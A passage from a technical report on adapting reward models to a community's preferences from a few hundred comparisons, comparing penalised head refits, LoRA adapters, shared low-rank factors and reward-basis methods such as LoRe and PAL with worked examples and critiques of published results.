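In the business-plan example, the source's weight on directness is 0.8 and the near community's is 0.5. The two answers differ by 1.5 in directness, and the near community prefers A with probability 0.72, so one comparison contributes 0.72 × 0.28 × 1.5² ≈ 0.45 units of information. Suppose the team expects weights to differ from the source's by about 0.3, which makes λ equal to 1/0.3², or 11.1. If the unpenalised estimate lands exactly on 0.5, the fit gives these results:

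| Comparisons | Information | Standard error without a penalty | Fraction of the distance moved | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.56 |
| 300 | 136 | 0.09 | 92% | 0.52 |

With 25 comparisons, the standard error is as large as the difference the team is trying to detect, so going halfway is a sensible hedge.

These figures are optimistic. Information depends on the square of x, so pairs that differ in directness by 0.5 instead of 1.5 carry a ninth as much, and 300 of them would move the weight only to 0.63. Correlated judgements from the same people reduce the information further, roughly by the design effect. Information also falls when the qualities vary together. If the blunter answer is always the less formal one, the comparisons cannot show whether members dislike bluntness or informality.

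The value of λ also cannot carry over from three features to 4,096. Suppose the team has scaled every feature so that its differences have variance 1. Independent deviations of size τ in 4,096 weights then change a typical margin by √4,096 × τ, or 64τ. With τ = 0.3, the change is about 19, which would push nearly every predicted probability close to 0 or 1. To keep the typical change at 1, the team needs τ = 1/64, which gives λ = 1/τ² = 4,096.

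The head can still learn from 300 comparisons under such a heavy penalty because the features of a language model overlap, and much of their variation usually lies along a limited number of directions. The shrinkage formula applies approximately to each direction, with x² replaced by the variance along it. If choices are close to evenly split, the weight along a direction with 10% of the total variance moves 88% of the way to its local estimate, while the weight along one with 0.1% moves only 7% of the way. The penalised head therefore learns broad differences between responses quickly and subtle ones very slowly.

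### Fewer weights, or more

The smallest correction multiplies every source margin by a single factor, the slope a, which the team has already estimated to check calibration. A positive slope changes the model's confidence but not its rankings, so it cannot raise preference accuracy.

Rescaling may still be enough when the features suit the task. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared a two-parameter rescaling (a slope and an intercept) with a refitted head on their company's decision model, a language model whose output layer gives probabilities for multiple-choice answers. They used the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities (lower is better), on benchmarks that don't represent a community. On two benchmarks with 1,600 labels each, refitting the head improved the score by only 0.001 and 0.002. It helped more with 400 labels, lowering the score from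 0.328 to 0.318 on JudgeBench and from 0.212 to 0.185 on RewardBench 2. Refitting the existing head also did slightly better than fitting a new one at 400 labels, while the new head was ahead by 0.001 at 1,600. That pattern would be expected from shrinkage, though the gaps are small and the two sizes come from different benchmarks.

As a middle option between fitting one parameter and fitting 4,096, the team can fit weights for only the main directions of variation. Principal component analysis finds these directions. It needs no labels if the team skips the usual subtraction of the average, because swapping the two responses in a pair then leaves the result unchanged. With 20 directions and 300 comparisons, the team has 15 comparisons per weight. The weights for the first 20 directions can change freely and the rest keep their source values, which replaces the penalty's gradual shrinkage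 with a sharp cut-off.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, computed principal component directions from 550,000 comparisons and tested each of the first 100 as a separate reward head on qualities such as humour. On frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the best single direction predicted humour preferences with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for one head trained on the same comparisons. For user-friendliness, the figures were 79.8% and 50.6%. Luo and colleagues picked the best direction by its score on the test set, which inflates the result, and each quality had little more than 80 test examples. But the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 64% on 80 examples, so the frozen features contained information that the trained head was not using.

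The rest of Luo and colleagues' method is less convincing. The mathematical argument that preference learning leads to principal directions depends on a constant whose sign the paper does not determine. The constant works out to −1/4, which would require a negative variance. To adapt to a new user, the method weights each direction by exp(−L), where L is its average log-loss on the user's comparisons. A direction whose loss is lower by 0.3, a large gap, gets only 1.35 times the weight of another, and more data does not increase that ratio. Luo and colleagues still report that the method beats a single head. For a community with 300 comparisons, ordinary logistic regression on the leading directions, with the source margin as an offset, would use the data better.

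Another way to limit the fit is to assume that only a few features matter. Yao and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, known as an L1 penalty, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If only k of the d weights matter, the best achievable error falls from the order of d/n to k log(d/k)/n. They tested this on a frozen 1-billion-parameter model with 2,048 features and two general preference datasets. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% at every training size they tried, and it left under 5% of the weights nonzero at 800 comparisons and just over 7% at 3,200. Their baseline had no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether an L1 penalty works better than a pull towards the source. A team could also apply the L1 penalty to δ, which would leave most source weights unchanged.

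A small multilayer network on top of the frozen features can represent preferences that a linear head cannot, such as liking formality only when the question is serious, but it has far more parameters. The two-layer network in one of Bose and colleagues' baselines has about 2.4 million, or nearly 8,000 for each of 300 comparisons. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) adapted much narrower networks to synthetic users with ten examples each and got poor results, while a refitted linear layer only matched the unadapted model. With a few hundred comparisons, a team that expects two qualities to interact would do better to add that interaction as a single extra feature.

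### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation over people

The team rarely knows τ, so it chooses λ by testing. If it has 80 people and holds back 20 for the final test, it divides the other 60 into five groups of 12. For each candidate λ, it fits the head on four groups, measures the log-loss on the fifth, and repeats this until it has measured the loss on every group once. It then picks a λ with a low average loss and refits the head on all 60 people.

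Candidate values of λ should increase by a constant factor, for example by about three each time from 10 to 100,000, and the unchanged source model should also be a candidate. Log-loss is a better criterion than accuracy here because it responds to small changes in the margins, while accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If several values do about equally well, the largest is the safest choice. A common rule is to choose the largest λ whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest, and the team should calculate that standard error from how much the loss varies across people.

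If the team split the comparisons at random instead, a loosely penalised head would score better by learning individual people's habits, and the team would choose too small a λ. The team can also set the penalty wrongly if its software averages the loss over comparisons, because the formula above sums it. With an averaged loss, the equivalent penalty is λ/n, which has to shrink when the final fit uses more data than each fold did.

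Yao and colleagues set their L1 penalty to 0.5/√n, following their theory, instead of tuning it. This avoids a noisy choice, but the rule doesn't account for how much a particular community differs from the source.

### Results from head-only refits

A limited literature search found no study that refits only the reward head on a few hundred comparisons from a real community. *PAFO* (2026) similarly trains one reward model on everyone's data first and then continues on a minority group's comparisons, but it describes this as fine-tuning the reward model and does not say that only the head is trained.

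The closest evidence is the pooled refit that Bose and colleagues used as a baseline. They trained the head on frozen features from an existing reward model and tested it on people from the same dataset whose data was not used in training. This is a fair test of refitting a head for a community if the dataset's whole population stands in for that community.

| Dataset | Comparisons used for the refit | Source model unchanged | Refitted head |
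|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 2,000 from 20 workers | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,000 from the same number of workers | 57.3% | 64.3% |
| PRISM | About 2,500 from 643 participants | 57.3% | 61.0% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 45,000 from 1,000 simulated users | 76.1% | 86.4% |

All of these refits used several times more data than a small community could supply. On TL;DR, the extra 1,000 comparisons added 4.3 points without adding any people, which suggests that at 2,000 comparisons much of the head's error was still noise in the weights. A penalty for moving away from the source head is meant to reduce this noise. Bose and colleagues do not describe using one, so a refit with such a penalty may do better than the table shows. The TL;DR gain probably also includes adjustment to the task, since a general-purpose reward model was applied to summaries of Reddit posts.

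### Information the features lack

A new head can use only the distinctions that the frozen model's features already represent, though it can reverse the preferences based on them. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, show how much the features matter. A new head trained with 1,600 labels on a general language model's features had a Brier score of 0.186 (lower is better). A reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 0.078 with only the two-parameter rescaling.

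A team can check whether the frozen model's features capture a quality without using up local comparisons. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on their internal features for six dimensions of preference. For the religious rule on lending, a language model could write a few thousand pairs of answers that differ only in whether they respect the rule, and community members could check a sample. The team would then train a probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer and test it on new prompts.

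If the probe succeeds but the refitted head's scores still don't reflect the rule, the features probably encode the rule in a direction with too little variance for 300 comparisons to change the head's weights much along it. The probe's output can then be added as a feature with its own lightly penalised weight, which a few dozen relevant comparisons may be enough to fit. If the probe fails even with thousands of examples, no linear head on those features will do better, and the correction requires changing the backbone.

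## Adding low-rank adapters inside the model

Updating every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory and requires storing a full copy of the model for each community. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to some of them.

### How an adapter changes the backbone

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. LoRA replaces W with

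W′ = W + (α/k) BA.

If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, then A is k × d_in and B is d_out × k, where k is the rank. The constant α scales the addition. *AILoRA* (2025) explains that the method assumes the weight changes a new task needs are low-rank.

Written out, the product is a sum of k terms:

BAx = b₁(a₁ · x) + … + b_k(a_k · x),

where a_i is a row of A and b_i is a column of B. Each a_i measures one property of the input, and b_i shifts the output in a fixed direction in proportion to that property. Suppose a middle layer carries the information that a loan charges interest, but later layers drop it before the final features. An adapter could pick it up in the middle layer and pass it on in a direction that reaches the reward head. A new head could not, because it sees only the final features.

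Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so before the first update the adapted model gives exactly the source's scores. If A and B both started at zero, training could not change either one. With G as the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the gradient for B is (α/k)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/k)BᵀG, and both are zero when A and B are zero. With a random A and a zero B, the first update changes only B, and A starts to change at the second. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) tests an alternative in which A and B both start with random values and their initial contribution is subtracted from the frozen weights. Both methods require keeping the source's reward head, because a new random head would discard the source's scores before training began.

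After training, the team can add BA to W once and run the model with no extra computation, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes. The team can instead keep the adapters separate and use one copy of the backbone for many communities.

The division by k keeps the early updates about the same size at every rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the k terms have the same expected first update, so dividing their sum by k gives an average that doesn't depend on k. In its experiments, the learning curves for different ranks were almost identical early in training. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that the same division slows learning at high ranks, so much that a high rank does no better than a very low one. Training on 300 comparisons ends early, so the choice between rank 4 and rank 16 probably matters less than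 the learning rate and the number of updates.

The team also has to choose which matrices to adapt. Attention matrices control how information moves between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) matrices process each token separately. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines got worse results that way. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, and adapting both kinds did no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone. These experiments trained language models to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems, so the ranking may differ for reward models.

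### Why a small adapter can still need a lot of data

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. That is 16 times the size of the reward head, and every adapted matrix needs its own A and B. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 2.7 million per unit of rank.

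| Correction | Trainable weights | Weights per comparison, with 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| New reward head | 4,096 | 14 |
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 65,536 | 218 |
| Rank-1 adapter on every matrix | 2.7 million | 9,100 |
| Rank-8 adapter on every matrix | 22 million | 73,000 |

Thinking Machines uses a similar count to argue that small adapters are big enough for reinforcement learning. A run with 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems provides at most 320,000 bits of information if each attempt is marked only right or wrong, and even a rank-1 adapter has more parameters than that. For a small community, this capacity is a risk, because 300 choices carry at most 300 bits and the adapter has ample room to memorise them all, including the careless ones.

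An adapter can still learn something useful from 300 comparisons, because training starts at the source model and the team can stop it before it gets far. Near the start, the reward changes almost linearly with the entries of B, so training behaves like logistic regression with millions of inputs. Take a direction along which the comparisons carry total information I, in the sense used for the penalised head. After t small steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the fit has moved a fraction

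1 − (1 − ηI)^t ≈ 1 − e^(−ηtI)

of the way from the source to the local estimate. With the head's penalty, the fraction was I/(I + λ), so 1/(ηt) plays roughly the role of λ. If ηtI is 1, the fit moves 63% of the way, and along a direction with a tenth of the information it moves only 10%. Most teams train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so the correspondence is loose in practice.

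### Keeping the adapter close to the source

Early stopping is therefore the main safeguard, and the team has to choose the stopping point carefully because one pass through 300 comparisons, in batches of 16, takes only 19 updates. The team can measure the log-loss on held-out people every few updates, using the same folds as for the head's penalty, then train the final adapter on everyone for the number of updates that gave the lowest loss.

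Studies with more data often stop after a single pass. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) did this when training whole reward models on datasets as small as 3,217 comparisons. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) did the same when training a language model with LoRA, because longer training on its small preference dataset could fit noise in the annotations. A single pass can still overfit if the learning rate is too high. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for updating all the weights, so a rate copied from one method won't suit the other.

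Weight decay shrinks the trainable weights a little at every update, but at ordinary settings it is far too weak to matter here. With an adapter, it pulls BA towards zero and the model back towards the source, much as the head's penalty does. In principle it also favours a low rank. For a given product M = BA, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of M's singular values, so penalising the two factors works like an L1 penalty on those singular values. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies each weight by 1 − η × decay at every update, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay of 0.1, 19 updates shrink the weights by about 0.01%.

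Penalising changes in the scores is more direct. The team collects pairs of responses that nobody has judged, computes the source model's margin on each, and adds

μ × average of (new margin − source margin)²

to the loss. These pairs cost no human effort, so there can be thousands of them, covering topics that the 300 comparisons never touched. A penalty on the weights gives less protection, because a tiny change in an early layer can alter scores across many topics. But the score penalty also resists changes that the community wants. If bluntness decides many of the unjudged pairs, the penalty will hold the model to the source's liking for bluntness. The team should draw most of them from topics where the source already predicted members' choices well, and choose μ by cross-validation over people.

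Several signs suggest that an adapter has overfitted:

- Its accuracy on the training pairs far exceeds what members' agreement with one another allows. If the ceiling is about 80%, a training accuracy of 98% means that the adapter has memorised individual choices.
- The log-loss on held-out people rises while their preference accuracy stays flat. The model is becoming overconfident without ranking responses any better.
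- Two runs that differ only in the random start of A, or in the order of the data, rank many held-out pairs differently.
- Scores change a lot on topics that the local comparisons never covered.

If the adapter does not beat the penalised head on held-out people, the team should use the head.

### Tests with few comparisons

Few studies measure language reward-model adapters trained on fewer than 1,000 comparisons. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) trained rank-16 adapters to judge progress in text-based environments, using 35,000 pairs for each environment. SCPO's country fine-tuning of Tülu 3 appears to have used adapters on much smaller datasets, and it barely helped.

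The most detailed small-data test comes from robotics. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with reward models that scored a simulated robot's actions on tasks such as closing a drawer. They then adapted each model to a new style, such as keeping the arm on the right-hand side, using between 20 and 400 comparisons of short clips. A program chose between the clips by adding the original reward and the style reward, with an error rate of about 10%. The reward models were small networks with three hidden layers of 256 units. A rank-16 adapter for one of their 256-by-256 matrices has 8,192 weights.

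Marta and colleagues trained robots on the adapted rewards and measured how well the robots did the original task and followed the new style. These are some of their results, averaged over five runs. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Task | Comparisons | Original task, adapter | Original task, all weights updated | New style, adapter | New style, all weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
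| Drawer closing | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Drawer closing | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |
| Button pressing | 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Walking | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Walking | 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |

Across six tasks with two dataset sizes each, the adapter preserved more of the original task in all 12 cases but followed the new style better in only eight. Three of the four exceptions came at the smaller dataset size, which suggests that the adapter sometimes preserved the original task by changing less. On the drawer task, the adapted reward was also closer to the original on a standard measure of distance between reward functions (0.216, compared with 0.327 when all the weights changed). Giving the adapter more weight improved the style and hurt the original task. Varying the rank from 2 to 32 made little difference on the one task where the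 researchers tried it.

The pattern held on a real four-legged robot that had to follow a person from a particular side. After 100 comparisons, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the adapter and in 2 of 20 when all the reward model's weights had changed. With a third method, which generated extra training data from the model's own confident predictions, the robot succeeded in 15 trials but came close to hitting the person four times as often as with the adapter.

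Another baseline supports keeping the source's scores. It updated all the weights on a mix of the original and new comparisons, and in 11 of the 12 cases it did better on the original task than training on the new comparisons alone.

The results apply only partly to communities. The robot's owner still wanted the drawer closed, so any loss of the original reward was a failure. A community that dislikes what the original reward favors needs the model to lose part of that reward, and a method that preserves it will slow the adaptation. The robot's adapter was also about a thousand times smaller than a rank-8 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model.

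### Separate models for each community

Before adapters became common in this work, the straightforward approach was to fine-tune one model per community. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 subreddits, fine-tuning a copy of DialogRPT on each subreddit's votes. DialogRPT had already been trained on 133 million examples from Reddit to predict which replies people would favour. The best fine-tuned version ranked pairs of comments correctly 73.9% of the time. Besides the comments, it received the post's title and the time of posting, which significantly improved accuracy, so the figure partly reflects when people posted.

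This evidence comes from real communities, but ones with plenty of data. After training the predictors, Park and colleagues sampled 50,000 unused comments per subreddit for a later analysis. They had a language model rewrite each comment at five levels of a quality such as formality, then measured how the predicted score changed. A team could run the same check on an adapted reward model to see whether it has learned the community's taste for that quality or something that merely tends to accompany it.

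### Sharing one factor across communities

When each person has a separate model or adapter, one person's data can't improve another's model. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give everyone the same B and each person i their own A_i. The columns of B are directions in which a layer's output can change, and A_i determines which inputs trigger those changes for that person. Their algorithm fits B and every A_i together by maximising the probability of all the observed choices. It then builds a range of plausible rewards around each person's estimate and trains that person's language model to do well under the worst reward in the range, so that it can't exploit errors in the estimate.

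For a square matrix, sharing B saves less than half of the adapter weights, however many communities join, because each community still needs its own A_i. With 20 communities, one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, sharing B reduces the total from 1.31 million weights to 0.69 million.

The theoretical guarantee has the same limit. Liu and colleagues bound how much expected reward each person's language model loses compared with a target such as the best possible one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the average loss below ε takes a number of comparisons per person proportional to

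k(d_out/N + d_in) / ε²,

where N is the number of people. (The paper prints 1/ε, but the bound it relies on contains a square root, which gives 1/ε².) More people reduce the cost of learning B, but the term k·d_in for A_i stays. In the example above, the bracket times k is 34,406 for 20 people and never falls below 32,768, compared with 65,536 for separate adapters and 16.8 million for training the whole matrix.

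The result depends on strong assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or something similar, and the model can represent each person's true reward.
- Scores change smoothly with the weights, and sample averages track the true averages closely for every candidate reward.
- Training finds the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

The bound also contains error terms that more data does not remove. One grows with the part of people's corrections that k shared directions cannot express. In the version for a single person, another is the squared distance between that person's true correction and its best approximation in the shared directions. This term would be large for a community unlike all the others. The bound gets weaker if people's corrections barely use some of the k directions, since the data then contain little information about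 those directions.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the reward models predicted the choices of the five most active workers in the Reddit TL;DR data. Each worker supplied 5,373 training comparisons, about 18 times as many as a community with 300 would have. The adapters had rank 32 and covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer. Thinking Machines' results are evidence against that choice. The adapters also had to learn what people in general like in a summary, because Liu and colleagues started from language models rather than a finished reward model.

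The shared method reached 74.65% on Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for what Liu and colleagues call the state of the art. On the older GPT-J 6B, the scores were 66.93% and 66.13%. With 6,190 validation comparisons, each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so the gain on GPT-J could easily be noise. The researchers tried three versions of their method, and a different one performed best on each model. Both of these versions first trained one adapter on everyone's comparisons and then let the individual factors separate. Sharing B worked better than sharing A, although earlier research on other tasks had favoured sharing A.

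The experiment used data from all five workers to fit the shared factor B, so it doesn't show how well the method adapts to someone new. A new community could keep B fixed and fit only its own A_i, but it would still have to fit 32,768 weights for each adapted 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, eight times as many as in the reward head.

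## Reweighting a shared set of reward functions

A team with 300 local comparisons can estimate ten numbers far better than it can estimate 4,096. It can shrink the correction to about that size if data from many source users has already shown how people's preferences tend to differ. The reward for user or community i is then

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y).

The functions R_1 to R_B are the reward basis, which everyone shares, and w_i is a list of B weights. Developers fit the basis and the source users' weights together, then freeze the basis, so a newcomer's comparisons determine only the newcomer's weights.

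The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which predicts how a person would rank items from the choices of people with similar tastes. It puts everyone's rewards into a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, and assumes the table is the product of two thin matrices. A language model can produce too many responses for each to have its own column, so LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, replaces the columns with functions that can score any response.

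### How LoRe fits the basis and the weights

LoRe computes its basis from the frozen features of an existing reward model, R(x, y) = Aφ(x, y), where A has B rows of 4,096 weights. Each row is a reward head. If z_ij is the feature difference in user i's j-th comparison, and n_i is the number of comparisons from that user, the training loss is

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_j −log σ(w_i · A z_ij).

Dividing by n_i gives every source user the same influence, however many comparisons they supplied. LoRe also requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which means they lie on a simplex.

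For a newcomer, LoRe minimises the same loss with A fixed. The result is still a reward head on frozen features, because w · Aφ = (Aᵀw) · φ, but it has to be a weighted average of the B heads in A. If B is 10, 300 comparisons provide 30 per weight. Fitting the newcomer's weights is convex, as is fitting a full head, but fitting A and the weights together is not, because they are multiplied, so different random starts can lead to different bases.

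The basis itself takes much more data. Ten heads have 40,960 weights, and each source user adds ten more.

### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues measured preference accuracy on new users, whose comparisons were not used to learn the basis. PAL, a related method by Chen and colleagues, also gives each new user a short list of weights.

| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | Pooled refit | PAL | LoRe |
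|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 9 | 87.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 2,000 source comparisons | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 3,000 source comparisons | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 3.87 on average | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

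The PersonalLLM results were obtained under ideal conditions. In the most diverse setting, each simulated user follows almost exactly one of ten existing reward models, so the method only has to identify which one from the nine comparisons. The simulated users never make mistakes, and each comparison pairs a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. LoRe's lead over the pooled refit shrinks from 6.9 points to 3.0 as the users become more alike.

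On TL;DR, where the preferences come from real people, LoRe's lead depends heavily on the amount of source data. The extra 1,000 source comparisons improved LoRe by only 0.5 points but helped the pooled refit much more, which cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4. Much of the larger lead therefore came from a noisy baseline.

The error bars also look too small. The unadapted source model scored 56.3% on the source workers and 57.3% on the new ones, in both settings. Averaging over 20 random regroupings of the workers should nearly remove a gap like that, so the 20 repeats probably used the same two groups each time. If so, the reported standard deviations of about 1 point don't include the variation from choosing a different 20 workers as the new group.

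### Can four comparisons add ten points?

The PRISM result is the most striking and the hardest to explain. LoRe beat the pooled refit by ten points with about four comparisons from each new participant. With roughly 2,500 test comparisons, the sampling error is near 1 point, so chance cannot account for the gap.

Four comparisons could, in principle, help that much. Suppose people come in two equally common types, who have opposite preferences on some pairs and the same preferences on the rest. A model given a person's type predicts 80% of their choices, and a pooled model predicts 61%, which implies that the types disagree on 63% of pairs. If the model assigns each newcomer to the type that matches more of their four comparisons, choosing at random when there is a tie, it picks the right type 85% of the time and predicts 74% of choices. If a model given the type predicts only 75% of choices,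 the same procedure reaches 69%.

So the reported 71.0% is possible if almost all disagreement is about one either-or question and the basis captures that question perfectly. Real preferences are unlikely to be so simple. LoRe also learned its basis from only about 2,500 source comparisons, though even two basis functions have 8,192 weights.

A weak baseline may explain part of the gap, because the pooled refit had to learn its 4,096 weights from the same few comparisons. PAL's drop from 70.8% on the source participants to 59.0% on new ones is also puzzling, since LoRe scored 71.0% on both.

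Giving every newcomer the average of the source users' weights would show how much the four comparisons contribute. Chen and colleagues suggest using this average for people who haven't supplied any comparisons. If it scored close to 71% on PRISM, LoRe's advantage would come mostly from a better shared reward, not from the newcomers' own data. Bose and colleagues don't describe such a test. They report that accuracy on new users rose steadily as those users supplied more comparisons, so the comparisons helped, but this doesn't show how much of the ten-point gain came from them. Other researchers' reruns of LoRe and PAL, covered later under data needs, help check this figure. Until someone explains the gain, a team shouldn't plan on getting ten points from four comparisons per person.

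### PAL's ideal points and prototypes

PAL builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In that model, each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers whichever item lies closer to it. In the first of PAL's two versions, a person's ideal point a is a weighted average of K shared prototype points, with weights that again lie on the simplex. A neural network learns the space in which distances match people's choices.

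The link to a reward basis is clearest when the network is a linear map, f(x) = Lx. Let x_A and x_B be the features of two responses, and let M = LᵀL. A's lead is B's squared distance from the ideal point minus A's, which works out to

(x_Bᵀ M x_B − x_Aᵀ M x_A) + 2(x_A − x_B)ᵀ M a.

The bracketed part is the same for everyone. The rest is linear in a, and therefore in the person's weights on the prototypes, so PAL's reward is one shared reward plus a weighted sum of K others. With a deeper network, this decomposition no longer holds exactly, and fitting a newcomer's weights may not be a convex problem.

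In the second version, each prototype is a function that maps a prompt to a direction, and the score measures how well a response lines up with the weighted average of those directions. This reward is linear in the weights, and Bose and colleagues point out that it is a special case of their own factorisation.

Chen and colleagues say that 10 to 20 comparisons from a new user are enough, but they tested this on an easy problem. They used a version of TL;DR in which length alone decides the preferred summary, and most users prefer longer summaries while the rest prefer shorter ones. The model only had to learn which of the two each newcomer preferred, and a single comparison is almost enough to determine that. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each newcomer, a PAL model that also trained its backbone scored 91.6% on new users and 92.8% on source users. A smaller model with a frozen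 backbone scored 74.7% and 79.5%. The paper's headline 36-point improvement on new users is over a personalisation method that treats all newcomers alike, so it mostly measures the benefit of adapting at all.

In a simulation with more varied tastes, where users could fall anywhere between the prototypes, new users needed about 40 comparisons to match the accuracy for source users.

The paper also proves a bound on how much worse a newcomer's fitted model is than the best possible model with K prototypes. With N source users, D features and m comparisons from the newcomer, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

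√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m).

The second term supports the main claim, because the number of comparisons a newcomer needs grows with the number of prototypes, not the number of features. Halving this term takes four times as many comparisons. The first term is the error from learning the shared parts imperfectly, and more local data does not reduce it. With 4,096 features and ten prototypes, it falls below 1 only with more than 17 million source users. The loss in this analysis never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at any realistic scale, although actual performance may be much better. The proof also assumes a linear map and randomly drawn items. The bound measures the shortfall from the best K-prototype model, so it leaves out the error for a newcomer whom no mix of the prototypes fits.

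PAL's results on images suggest that a newer architecture can outperform older ones for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the previous best method on a dataset of image preferences even with a single prototype, and so without any personalisation. They attribute this to the dataset's strict rubric. LoRe's advantage on PRISM could also have causes other than adaptation.

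### Learning features from disagreement

Reward Features, by Barreto and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum but allows any weights, including negative ones. It also trains the whole backbone together with the source users' weights, so the model can learn features that explain why those users disagree. LoRe must extract them from a backbone trained on pooled choices.

The main test used synthetic users and a 2-billion-parameter model. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, or how many of its words also appear in the prompt. The researchers learned 32 reward functions from 60 source users, then fitted weights on those functions for 500 new users. A pooled model with no adaptation scored 62.6%.

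| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, adaptation did worse than leaving the pooled model alone. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain three or five choices, and the method as described does not favour the combinations that are common among source users. Pulling the new weights towards the source users' average should prevent most of this loss, and a meta-learned starting point serves the same purpose. The users here are synthetic and may differ in more ways than PRISM participants do. Still, when given about as many comparisons as LoRe had on PRISM, a very similar method did worse than a pooled model, which is another reason to be cautious about the ten-point gain.

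Most of the improvement comes from the first 30 comparisons. Going from 30 to 90 added only 2.4 points, so a community with several hundred comparisons would have little trouble fitting 32 weights. The result would then depend more on how well the shared reward functions suit the community than on the amount of local data.

Barreto and colleagues also tested a linear baseline, which refits the last layer of the pooled model for each new user. With ten comparisons it scored 62.9%, almost the same as the pooled model. They conclude that features learned without telling users apart cannot capture how users differ. They may be right, but the number of weights could also explain the result. The linear baseline had to fit 1,024 weights and Reward Features only 32, so ten comparisons might have been too few for the baseline even if its features were just as good. Reducing the pooled features to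 their 32 main directions before the refit would have made the comparison fairer.

A second experiment comes closer to adapting to a community. The researchers treated existing reward models as users. Each model had learned from many people's choices, so it represents something like a group's average taste. They learned the features from all but one model and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. They did this with eight reward models on one dataset and the ten in PersonalLLM on another. In most cases Reward Features matched or beat both the pooled model and the linear baseline. But the researchers had removed every pair on which fewer than three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the results overstate the benefit on ordinary prompts.

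*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* proposes the same kind of weighted sum and claims that about ten responses from a user are enough. Barreto and colleagues identify its distinctive contributions as a more stable way to initialise the joint fit and a method for choosing which comparisons to show a new user. Choosing comparisons is easier when there are few weights, because a few well-chosen pairs can distinguish between the basis functions.

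### Communities that no mix can reach

Weights on the simplex can only average the basis functions. In the business-plan example, suppose the source users produced two basis functions, with weights of (1.0, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) on thoroughness, formality and directness. An equal mix is (0.9, 0.5, 0.55), very close to the near community's (0.9, 0.5, 0.5). It gives response A a 74% chance of being preferred, and the true chance is 72%.

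The far community's weights are (0.9, 0.5, −0.7). If the first function has weight t, the mix has a directness weight of 0.2 + 0.7t, which is never below 0.2. Even the second function alone gives A a 56% chance of being chosen, while the far community chooses A only 30% of the time. Every mix therefore ranks this pair wrongly, and collecting more local comparisons would not change that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in PAL, which cannot fit users outside the region between its prototypes.

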